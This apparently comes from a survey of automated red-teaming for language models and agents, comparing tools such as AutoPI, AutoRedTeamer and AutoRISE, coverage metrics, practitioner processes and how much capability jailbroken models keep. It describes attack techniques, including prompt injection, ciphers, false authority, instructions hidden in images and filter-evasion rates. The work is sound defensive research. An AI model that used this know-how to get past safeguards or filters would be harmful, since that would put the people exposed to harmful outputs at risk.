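He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a Google system with two modules that propose tests. The Explore module looks for new kinds of weakness, and the Exploit module confirms and extends weaknesses that the system already suspects. They tested each module alone and then both together on an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Modules | ASR | Distinct vulnerabilities |
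|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Attack success rate here is the share of tests that succeeded, so a module can raise it by repeating what already works. A team that chose between the single modules by this rate would pick Exploit and find fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

A vulnerability in this count is a distinct combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, such as a mailbox or calendar. One method that works in two environments counts twice. The 81 vulnerabilities therefore don't necessarily involve three times as many techniques as the 24, and there is no fixed total from which to calculate a percentage. Counting vulnerabilities may be more useful to a developer than counting techniques, because each vulnerability identifies what the agent did wrong and where the instructions came in.

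The two measures can also rank defences differently. He and colleagues tested three defences on the same agent, and Damianakis and Psounis report how many of the 96 vulnerabilities each one removed:

| Defence | ASR | Vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities while hardly changing that rate. None of the three defenses reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

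### AutoPI and three other attackers

Damianakis and Psounis ran their main comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel booking. Each of its 949 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model.

The tests covered two versions of AutoPI and three rival tools. The full version of AutoPI tries every sub-technique in the taxonomy, then returns to those that failed. The other version starts from the benchmark's own fixed attack and keeps revising it. Among the rivals, PIMiner collects a library of strategies in advance, Climbing the Hill trains a model to attack, and AutoDojo optimises injections for each target without prior training.

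| Attacker | ASR | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full version | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, revising one attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, without the hardest scenarios | 5 | 21 | 38 |

The full version covered 91% of the techniques, and no rival covered more than 65%. But it had the lowest ASR of the four attackers that ran on all the scenarios. Without the hardest group of scenarios, which AutoDojo skips, its ASR was 73.6%, higher than AutoDojo's.

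The ASRs come from a comparison at roughly equal compute, though AutoDojo used more than its share. Compute is a better basis for comparison than the number of attempts, because AutoPI's 529 attempts per scenario used as much compute as about 32 by PIMiner. The coverage figures come from longer runs in which the rivals had more than an equal share of compute. PIMiner, for example, made 100 attempts per scenario. AutoPI's lead in coverage therefore isn't due to having more compute.

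AutoPI's lead is much smaller when each tool has the same number of successes. Damianakis and Psounis repeatedly drew 98 successes per tool at random and counted the different techniques among them. The full version of AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. PIMiner had nearly reached its final total at 98 successes, while AutoPI kept adding techniques over its remaining 300 or so.

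Many of those later techniques rarely worked. AutoPI covered six obfuscation techniques and four scenario-framing techniques, but these ten appeared in at most about 32 of its roughly 400 successes. Even rare successes are useful to a developer who wants to know that a weakness exists, but an attacker with a few tries would get more from Climbing the Hill.

Another concern is that AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them. To check the variety another way, they removed the attacker's goal from the successful texts and measured how far apart the texts were using two embedding models. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's texts were slightly more varied than PIMiner's on one model and less varied on the other. AutoPI's were more varied on both models when they excluded the scenarios that the benchmark's fixed attack already broke. AutoPI's attacks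 do seem to be varied, but its advantage over PIMiner is less clear by this measure than by the number of techniques, 31 against 22.

The three rival tools together covered 28 techniques, including all three that the full version of AutoPI missed, so the four tools combined succeeded at least once with every technique in the taxonomy. A team that already has several attack tools could get much of the benefit by running more than one and labelling the results.

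Few attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant target. In 97 scenarios, the full version of AutoPI had six successes across five classes, and Climbing the Hill had five across four classes. The benchmark's fixed attack accounts for four of AutoPI's successes and three of its classes, so the other two classes come from only two injections. AutoPI also had several times as many attempts per scenario as its rivals. These results can't show which tool is better against a well-protected model.

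### Narrow attacks make narrow training data

Developers train models to resist the attacks that red teams find, so a red team that keeps using one technique limits what the model can learn to resist. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes on Qwen3.6-35B included a claim of authority. A developer who trained on them would have thousands of words showing false claims of authority and almost none showing scenario framing, which appeared in one success.

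Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Researchers added to a model's training data automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates. This made the model slightly more vulnerable to a kind of attack not in the training data, whose attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

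Anthropic has reported a similar problem. When it trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) found that models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better when the same amount of training data contained a wider range of attack skills.

AutoPI's attacks may therefore be better training material than its rivals', but Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a model on either set. Breadth may also matter less than how often each technique appears. A model might learn very little about obfuscation from a handful of obfuscated attacks among 400, even though they count fully towards coverage.

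### How the count can mislead

Coverage depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the attacks. In the same run, the full version of AutoPI covered 100% of classes, 91% of techniques and 59% of sub-techniques. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill also covered 100% of classes. Obfuscation has eight techniques and output coercion has three, so a tool gains more technique coverage by succeeding with all the obfuscation techniques, although nothing suggests that obfuscation is more dangerous. Splitting a technique in two or adding a new one to the taxonomy changes the coverage of an old test, even if the attacks and the model stay the same.

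One success also counts as much as hundreds. He and colleagues deal with this by measuring how evenly the vulnerabilities they found are spread. If p is each category's share and there are K categories, then:

evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln K

Evenness is 1 when every category has an equal share and 0 when one category has everything. If 100 successes fall into four categories, coverage is 100% whether they split 25 each or 97, 1, 1 and 1, but evenness is 1 for the first split and 0.12 for the second. When He and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash to write the attacks, evenness across types of consequence was 0.90. With a smaller model, it was 0.59, because more of the vulnerabilities led to the same few consequences.

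Labelling can also inflate the count of techniques that work, because a text with five labels covers five techniques even if only one of them made the attack work. Three separate calls to a language model labelled each successful text, and a technique generally counted if two calls agreed. The rivals' texts averaged five or six sub-techniques each, while those from AutoPI's sweep averaged about two. This helped the rivals on a second benchmark, where few attacks succeeded. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques and AutoPI covered 8.8.

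Labelling errors can also inflate coverage, since one wrong label is enough to add a technique. In a check, 89% of the sub-technique labels from a single call matched one researcher's judgement. Requiring two votes should remove some of the errors. But the techniques that depend on one or two successes are the most likely to be mistakes, and a team could check those by hand in a few minutes.

AutoPI stops at the first success in each scenario, so techniques late in its testing order have fewer chances to succeed. A technique with no recorded success may have failed every time it was tried, or AutoPI may have stopped before trying it where it would have worked. A team therefore shouldn't assume that the target is safe against such techniques.

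Finally, AutoPI requests one sub-technique at a time, while real attackers often combine them. *PIAtlas* found that the typical attack template in public datasets uses three techniques from two classes. As with the MLCommons test, a model that resists every technique used alone, and so has a coverage of zero, may still fail against a combination. The 132 sub-techniques make 8,646 pairs, and trying each pair once on each of the 949 AgentDojo scenarios could take 8.2 million runs of the agent, about 27 times as many as AutoPI's full test. Damianakis and Psounis suggest limiting such a search to the most promising sub-techniques, which would make it practical but still leave most combinations untested.

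## Agents that add new attacks and decide which to use

The full version of AutoPI tries only the techniques in its taxonomy, so a person has to extend the taxonomy before it can try others. Dreadnode's agent also depends on a library that people maintain, and Jailbreak Foundry implements new attacks but doesn't decide which to run. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that both adds new attacks and decides which to run. It could help a red team keep up with new jailbreaks, but it also invents attacks, which adds to the number of possible tests.

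### How AutoRedTeamer adds an attack

AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, has two agents. The first searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each one on novelty, difference from attacks already in the library, and reported success. From the highest-scoring papers, it proposes attacks that don't need access to the target's internals. It also proposes its own attacks by combining ideas from several papers.

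A language model then writes each attack as a program and tries it on some HarmBench requests. If the ASR is below 30%, the agent revises the program. Attacks that pass go into the library, along with their first results.

Reported success can be a poor guide to what will work on a current model. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) rebuilt published attacks on computer-using agents as hand-written templates. The attacks had reported ASRs as high as 98% on GPT-4o, but none of 140 multi-step tests succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The templates may have been weaker than the original attacks, and an agent that implements attacks from papers could weaken them too.

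The 30% threshold could reject an attack that works on only 10% of requests, even if no other attack works on those. Whether an attack passes also depends on the target model. The finished system had an ASR of only 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so every attack would probably have failed a trial on that model.

The trials also seem to have been small. Zhou and colleagues report 82 language model calls outside the main evaluation, or about ten for each of the eight attacks they say the agent added. In a trial of ten requests, an attack with a true success rate of 20% would pass about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would fail about one time in six.

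*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, keeping a new attack if it succeeds on at least one request that the existing library failed on. This preserves unusual attacks, but one lucky success or judging error is enough for an attack to be kept.

### How the memory guides selection

AutoRedTeamer's second agent runs the tests. It can start from a specific request or write its own requests from a broad category of harm. Its memory has three parts:

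- earlier requests and the attacks the agent chose for them
- each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses
- the attacks already applied to the current request.

For a new request, the agent looks up similar earlier ones and the attacks that worked on them. A language model then picks an attack and gives a reason, favouring past successes but sometimes choosing an attack it has rarely used. AutoRedTeamer can apply one attack on top of another, whereas the schedulers described earlier try separate attacks in turn. Its memory therefore also records which sequences work.

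Zhou and colleagues started with four attacks written by people. Adding eight more raised the number of ordered pairs of attacks from 12 to 132, so the agent that adds attacks makes it harder for the other agent to choose which to use.

### AutoRedTeamer's results

The main experiment used 240 HarmBench requests and four models from 2023 and 2024, all long since replaced. The table shows ASRs, and the last column gives the number of language model calls per request on Llama 3.1 70B.

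| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 14 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own strategy library | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 8 |
| Tree search | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 762 |
| Repeated rewriting | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 26 |
| One expert-written prompt | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | – |

AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o, but it needed about 60,000 calls beforehand to build its library. Zhou and colleagues say that only AutoRedTeamer had a nontrivial attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the expert-written prompt in AutoRedTeamer's starting library reached half of AutoRedTeamer's rate without any search.

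The AutoRedTeamer paper also reports a 46% reduction in computation, which matches the drop from 26 calls per request for repeated rewriting to 14 for AutoRedTeamer. But AutoRedTeamer took longer to run on Llama, at 4 hours 25 minutes compared with 1 hour 36 minutes for repeated rewriting.

To test the memory, Zhou and colleagues removed it, then tried random selection:

| Selection on GPT-4o | ASR | Calls per request | Tokens |
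|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 69% | 16 | 19,000 |
| Without memory | 43% | 24 | 26,000 |
| Random | 12% | 20 | 23,000 |

The memory clearly helped this system, but the other two versions are weak baselines. Repeated rewriting, one of the attacks in the library, had an ASR of 53% by itself on the same model, so always choosing it would have beaten both of them. Random selection may have done badly because it stacked attacks that garbled the request. A fairer baseline would have tried the attacks in order of past ASR, which worked well in the scheduling experiment as long as the defences hadn't changed.

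Zhou and colleagues also ran the memory's ten best combinations separately on Llama. The most successful was a pair of attacks from the starting library, with an ASR of 83%, about the same as the whole system's. That figure is probably a little high, because it is the best of ten results. Still, once the agent had found this pair, a team could have used it on every request without further selection.

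The new attacks made less difference. The ASR on Llama was 75% with only the attacks written by people, 78% with only the agent's additions, and 82% with both.

### Memory on newer models

Later studies have tested similar systems on newer models. In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), removing the attack memory reduced successful jailbreaks of a Qwen3.5 model from 140 to 108 out of 150 requests. This drop is smaller than AutoRedTeamer's but far too large to be due to chance.

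Wen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a library of 16 attacks and at most ten tries per request. Their memory gives each attack a score for each kind of harm:

score = average past result + 0.45 × √(log N / n)

Here n is the number of times the attack has run on that kind of harm, and N is the total for all attacks. The second term is larger for attacks with few tries, so the system doesn't abandon them too early. Compared with random order, choosing the attack with the highest score raised the average ASR from 63.9% to 72.0% on AdvBench and from 60.7% to 68.1% on HarmBench. The gain was modest partly because ten random tries already include most of a 16-attack library.

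When Wen and colleagues let the system write new attacks for the requests it had failed on, the average ASR on five models rose by 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. Those requests also got up to 20 more tries, which could explain much of the increase. An older method that doesn't write new attacks gained 17.8 points on HarmBench when its limit rose from 10 tries to 30, though it started from a lower ASR. The strongest evidence that the new attacks help comes from GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, where the ASR rose from 13.9% to 62.5%. None of the four comparison methods gained more than 17 points there.

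Zhou and colleagues warn that an adaptive system may find narrow weaknesses that don't generalise, and Wen and colleagues' results partly support this. One new attack worked on 44.4% of unused requests against the model it was developed for, but on none against GLM 5.2. But another worked better against both other models tested than against its original target.

A memory can also credit the wrong tool for a success. In *RedEvoAgent* (2026), the attacking model favoured some tools even when they couldn't jailbreak the target. If several tools run before a success, the memory has to credit the one that caused it, or it will reinforce this preference. Removing the step that assigns credit lowered performance by 5.7 points.

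### AutoRISE and the score with several parts

*AUTORISE* (2026), by Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri of Microsoft, lets a coding agent edit the program that generates the attacks, not just the library. The agent can change how the program combines techniques and which ones it sends to each model. The program runs for five minutes, and three language models judge the answers by majority vote. The agent keeps its edit if the score rises and otherwise undoes it. It can't change the scoring program.

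Because an agent can raise its ASR by repeating what already works, Gautam and colleagues use a score with several parts:

score = 0.6 × ASR + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm coverage + target coverage)

- Diversity is the average difference in meaning between the prompts in a run, as measured by an embedding model.
- Novelty is the share of prompts that aren't close to any from the last three runs.
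- Harm coverage is the share of eight kinds of harm with at least three successes.
- Target coverage is the share of target models with at least one success.

An agent can repeat itself a good deal under these weights. Novelty adds at most 0.1, so a 17-point rise in ASR makes up for losing all of it. An attack can also count as novel again after three runs without it. The score doesn't measure how many techniques an agent uses, so an agent could get full marks for coverage with a single technique that works on every kind of harm and every model.

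Gautam and colleagues compared three levels of freedom over 30 runs against GPT-4.1. These are averages from the later runs:

| What the agent could change | ASR | Score | Part of the score not from ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Settings and a library of templates | 64% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| The whole program | 79% | 0.72 | 0.25 |

The last column is the score minus 0.6 times the ASR, and its maximum is 0.40. Greater freedom made the attacks more successful, but it didn't improve the other parts of the score. When the agent could only add templates, each new one restored novelty for one or two runs, and diversity stayed near 0.40 no matter how large the library grew.

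The two main searches also relied on a few techniques. Against four moderately protected models, three of the nine starting techniques produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and two techniques that the agent added, one based on encoding and one on long runs of examples, produced 97% of the successes. The score didn't produce a balanced set of techniques. It may have prevented even more repetition, but there was no comparison run scored on ASR alone to test this.

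Gautam and colleagues saved 200 successful prompts from each search. On five models not used in the searches, prompts from the first search had an average ASR of 40.0%, compared with 23.0% for prompts from *Jailbreak Distillation*. But the first search's prompts had an ASR of only 3% on GPT-5.2, one of the five models. Prompts from the second search that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time, so a team should retest a successful prompt before adding it to a library.

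### Why one good attack isn't enough

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested an attacking agent with more than 200 strategies against AI agents in simulated workplaces. They found that some strategies succeeded nearly every time for one kind of harm, such as leaking data, but none was best for every kind. These results come from only one of 14 domains, customer relations. The attacking agent also chose when to use each strategy, so the success rates partly reflect which goals it tried them on.

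Wen and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks when they ran every attack on every request. The attack with the highest average ASR, 42.1%, never succeeded on AdvBench requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best single attack for each model and benchmark succeeded on 54.0% of requests, while at least one of the 16 attacks succeeded on 72.6%. A library therefore needs some attacks with low average ASR, which a strict validation threshold or a score based mainly on ASR would tend to remove.

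### Whether discovery outpaces checking

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents have produced new attack algorithms without human intervention, so the supply of techniques is becoming automated too.

More compute certainly produces more successful prompts. AutoRISE found 579 for $41 against the moderately protected models, at a nearly steady rate. Against the two stronger models it found 258 for $75, most of them after a long unproductive period. But a few techniques produced nearly all of these successes, so the number of techniques could be growing much more slowly. The claim that it grows steadily with compute is an inference, and the template library's stalled diversity is some evidence against it. People may also still be needed to discover new attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), about a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, acknowledges that humans may find classes of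 attack that the model doesn't consider.

The evidence that judging needs people is stronger. AutoRISE's judges first used StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. When Gautam and colleagues compared the verdicts with 1,100 human labels, about a third of the responses marked as harmful weren't harmful, often because the model had only discussed the topic. New instructions cut that share to about 9%. Without the human labels, the agent would have spent time improving attacks that didn't work.

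*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a group of attacking agents raised its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.7% to 46.7%, but none of the answers contained usable harmful content.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a separate check for each of their 3,876 attack tasks, such as whether money had actually left an account. The whole project, including the simulated workplaces, took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours, which would have cost $800,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Model costs added $120,000. The checks can be reused, so later attacks on the same tasks need much less human work.

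The argument that people are needed for repairs is weaker, because AutoRedTeamer and Jailbreak Foundry both revise failing programs automatically. However, a program that passes may still differ from the published attack. None of these studies compared how fast people review attacks with how fast an agent adds them, so the claim that discovery is outpacing validation is still an inference.

Automation probably eases the problem of having more attacks than a team can run if the team wants to find a weakness, because new attacks take less effort to implement and an agent with a good memory finds a working one in fewer tries. It probably makes the problem worse if the team wants to show that a model is resistant, because an agent whose memory favours past successes will leave most of the new combinations untested.

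## How practising teams narrow the choice

Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025, first works out what a system can do and whom it could harm. It then looks for attacks that could cause that harm, whereas the methods described so far select from an existing collection of attacks.

### Starting from the product and the harm

Microsoft's team describes an attack in five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that let the attack work, and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm, so some of the team's tests involve no jailbreak.

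A team that knows the product can rule out many attacks before running them. Microsoft's team, for example, considers advanced encoding attacks a waste of effort on small models, which may be unable to read an encoded request. How the model is used also matters, because an error in a summary of a patient's records could do far more damage than an error in a short story, even if the same model wrote both.

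In one case, the team tested whether a model that accepts an image together with a text prompt would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when the request was in the text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in the image instead. Its safety training was evidently weaker for images than for text. The attack needed no search algorithm or access to the model's internals, but a team with thousands of text attacks and no image attacks would have missed it.

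The team argues that real attackers mostly use simple methods like this one because they take little effort and often work. That is a good reason to try simple attacks first, but a weaker reason to test only those, since none of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

Microsoft's advice to start from harms comes from experience rather than an experiment. Nobody has tested the same products with and without this approach, so the number of failures a team finds or misses by using it is unknown. The team will probably miss harms that none of its members thought of.

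### The eight phases of the OWASP manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released in October, sets out a similar approach as an eight-phase procedure. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when a draft came out for comment in July. The table's last column gives each phase's likely effect on the choice of attacks.

| Phase | What the team does | Effect on selection |
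|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Sets objectives, skills and rules of engagement | Excludes harms and methods outside the agreed scope |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Studies the target's behaviour and defences, and may infer the model family from its refusals | Points to attacks that worked on related models |
| 3. Surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then adds known threats to the map | Produces the test plan |
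| 4. Exploitation | Runs the attacks, grouped by the harm they target | Shows which attacks deserve follow-up |
| 5. Persistence and escalation | Checks whether a compromise outlasts the chat or gives the attacker forbidden powers | Adds attacks on memory and tools |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | Measures what data leaked, how far the damage spread and how severe it was | Ranks the successes |
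| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Calculates the ASR, false positives and other measures | Allows comparison with later versions |
| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | Writes a detection rule for each confirmed exploit and adds the attack to automated tests | Fixes part of the next test plan |

Teams make the main choice in the third phase, based on the system's design. If a chatbot accepts only text and reads no outside documents, the team can drop attacks that use images, audio or planted instructions. If it remembers earlier messages, the team keeps attacks that build up over a conversation. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a separate guide, also puts objectives, the system and the threats before attack scenarios.

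A map of this kind removes irrelevant attacks, but it doesn't rank the relevant ones. Role-play, false authority and encoding can all reach a chatbot through the same text box. A team that can't run them all needs another rule, such as a minimum coverage of technique classes or one of the scheduling policies described earlier.

The examples in a manual can also influence what its readers test. The appendix includes NeuralTrust's own conversation attack, which promotes the company, but the attack has also worked on leading models.

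### Paying outsiders for whatever works

In a bug bounty or competition, the organiser defines what counts as a success and pays for it, and outsiders choose the attacks. This brings in ideas that the company's own staff may not have. For example, the best performer in the original Arena, a contest platform run by the security company Gray Swan, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan opened a redesigned Arena in October with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios weekly until November 2. The contest was for indirect prompt injection against agents, so someone who found a new way to get weapons advice from a chatbot had no reason to enter. The sponsors' definition of success limits which harms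 testers look for, even when testers can use any technique.

Prizes also favour attacks that succeed quickly. In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, some open models were jailbroken within minutes, while the better-protected ones took many hours. A tester who wants to earn money may reasonably give up on a technique that would take a week, although a determined criminal might not.

Duplicate findings can help a red team roughly estimate how many working attacks exist, but bounties commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw, so later finders have little reason to write it up. Suppose one tester finds 20 working attacks, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. If the two worked independently and every attack was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, of which they have found 25. Some attacks are much easier to find than others, so the true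 total is probably higher.

The bounty submissions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* also suggest that outsiders' attacks can cluster around one technique. Of the paper's 28 jailbreaks, 15 came from Anthropic's bounty programme, and 11 of those hide the request in a cipher. A company that relied on these 15 would know much more about ciphers than about persuasion. The researchers chose which submissions to include, so the share of ciphers among all submissions may differ.

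Testers may also keep their best attacks to themselves. Someone with a method that works on several models could save it for a contest with a larger prize. This incentive is plausible but hard to measure. Other attacks stay private by agreement. Gray Swan, for example, runs closed arenas for AI companies, where vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements. The company that pays can fix the weakness, but other teams can't add the attack to their libraries.

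The supply of good testers is limited too. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than testing chatbots did. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but he said it would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep them interested.

Finally, a list of winning attacks doesn't show how many other attempts failed. A contest with no winners could mean that the model is secure or that few skilled people entered. To tell the difference, the organiser would have to record the failed attempts.

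### How much capability a jailbreak leaves

Once a team has some successful attacks, it has to decide which ones to investigate, fix and retest first. One consideration is how useful the model remains after the jailbreak, since an attacker gains little from a model that complies but can no longer reason well.

Anthropic's researchers tested this by applying the 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five science benchmarks, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would.

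The table shows how much of each model's normal accuracy remained, averaged over the jailbreaks. These percentages follow from the published accuracies.

| Claude model | All five benchmarks | Mostly factual recall | Hardest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 67% | 61% |
| Sonnet 4 | 76% | 86% | 73% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 90% | 76% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 89% | 94% | 83% |
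| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92% | 98% | 94% |

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in more capable models. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 was still more accurate on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. A successful jailbreak therefore deserves higher priority on a stronger model, because the attacker gets a more capable assistant. Anthropic has since released more capable models, and the researchers expect the accuracy loss to keep shrinking.

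The loss of accuracy also depended on the kind of jailbreak. Attacks without ciphers, such as role-play and planted instructions, reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably but generally lowered the other models' by less than 10%. Complicated ciphers reduced accuracy more, and the loss shrank more gradually as models improved, partly because Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. This supports Microsoft's advice about encodings, but also means a team should test them again whenever a company upgrades the model.

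The benchmarks probably understate how much the jailbreaks reduce a model's performance. All the questions were multiple choice, so a model that understood nothing would still get some right by guessing. In a preliminary test, an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals did open-ended biology tasks under nine of the jailbreaks, and its average score fell by 40%. That figure is uncertain because the agent often stopped using the cipher it was supposed to use. A team that tests agents would need to measure the loss on tasks like its own.

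A jailbreak also has to get past any filters. The researchers sent 25 harmful biology requests to three protected models and recorded how often Anthropic's filter let the exchange through. Multiplying this share by the accuracy retained gives a rough score for comparing attacks:

| Attack | Passed the filter | Accuracy retained | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening text found by automated search | 92–100% | More than 95% | 87–100% |
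| False official context, on two of the models | 84% | 86–90% | 72–76% |
| Complex cipher | 52–92% | About 67% | 35–62% |
| Most of the others | Near zero | Varies | Near zero |

A ranking by filter evasion alone would tie the cipher's best result with the automated search's worst, but ranking by the product separates them. The product is only a rough guide, since it combines results from harmful and harmless questions, and an exchange could also pass the filter because the model refused.

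Most of the 28 jailbreaks, including many from the bounty programme, don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so a team that inherited such a collection would have to retest it.

### Scoring the request and the response

Retained accuracy measures the model's general ability under attack, not how much harm a particular answer could do. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale grades individual conversations. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if other companies adopt its approach.

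Graders score the request in each conversation before they read the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Working attack code scores higher than an explanation of the attack, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs to find a target.

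Together, the scores rate each finding as critical, high or medium. A working scanner for security flaws is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user named a target. Graders ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a security professional. They also score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't lower the severity by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces.

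This is more informative than a label based on the topic and the degree of compliance, such as the one Dreadnode's platform assigns. However, an attacker who leaves out the victim's name may get the same, equally dangerous scanner with a lower severity rating. In a jailbreak test, where every request is harmful by design, the score for the response probably matters more.

Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask for help with security are defenders. This affects how a team tests a fix, because a new filter that blocks every successful jailbreak may also block legitimate requests from customers.

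### Evidence from working red teams

There is little published evidence on how red teams divide their time, which tools they rely on or how often they retest after a fix. Dheekonda and colleagues say operators spend more time connecting attacks, transforms and scorers than probing the target, but they didn't measure this.

Two interview studies are more independent, though neither measured the work directly. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Several worried about sets of prompts that differ by only a few words, and one stressed efficiency because model access for large experiments is expensive. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single messages rather than conversations.

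These answers mostly describe academic research. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners agreed to take part. Companies often keep this work confidential, so the teams with the most experience of real products may be the hardest to study.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, including company red teamers, contractors and university researchers. Employers often narrowed the interviewees' choice of tests. At one social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed only the words on it. Teams often tested finished products just before release, which would leave little time to fix a serious problem and test again.

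Managers' interests can limit testing too. One contractor said that his bosses angrily ordered the team to halt its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. Participants gave vague and varied answers when asked whom their tests were meant to protect. That would make it hard to follow Microsoft's method, which depends on knowing who could be harmed.

Of the 15 participants in the main set of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they considered a poor fit for their work. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and the study came out before several of the systems described earlier. The study is reasonable evidence that teams don't always use the tools they have, but weak evidence about how teams use tools today.

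### An illustration with 2,000 test runs

The following plan illustrates how a small team might combine the ideas above. It is not a standard or a record of any team's practice. A run is one attack on one request, even if the attack takes a whole conversation.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to test a chatbot that answers customers' questions, accepts only text, remembers the conversation and reads only articles written by the company's staff. The red team can drop attacks that use images or audio. It can also drop attacks that rely on instructions planted in the articles, as long as nobody else can edit them. The team writes 40 harmful requests based on ways the chatbot could plausibly hurt customers or others, such as by giving dangerous advice about drugs.

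The team then picks eight relevant technique classes: role-play, innocent-looking context, false authority, direct orders to ignore the rules, rewording, encoding, other languages and gradual escalation over a conversation. It chooses two techniques from each class, using an experienced tester's judgement or past results on similar models.

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 40 requests × 5 tries | 200 |
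| Technique classes | 8 classes × 2 techniques × 40 requests | 640 |
| Repeats | 90 combinations of attack and request × 4 more tries | 360 |
| Adaptive follow-up | 20 requests × up to 20 tries | 400 |
| Retests after fixes | See below | 400 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

The plain requests show how often the chatbot misbehaves without a jailbreak. The second stage tries each technique once on every request. If a technique fails on all 40, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 7.5% on requests of this kind. That limit applies only to the two techniques chosen from each class.

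For the repeats, the team might take 45 successes and 45 failures, choosing the failures from the most dangerous requests. Repeating a success shows whether it was luck. Failures are worth repeating because an attack that works a fifth of the time has an 80% chance of failing on one try, but only a 33% chance of failing five times in a row.

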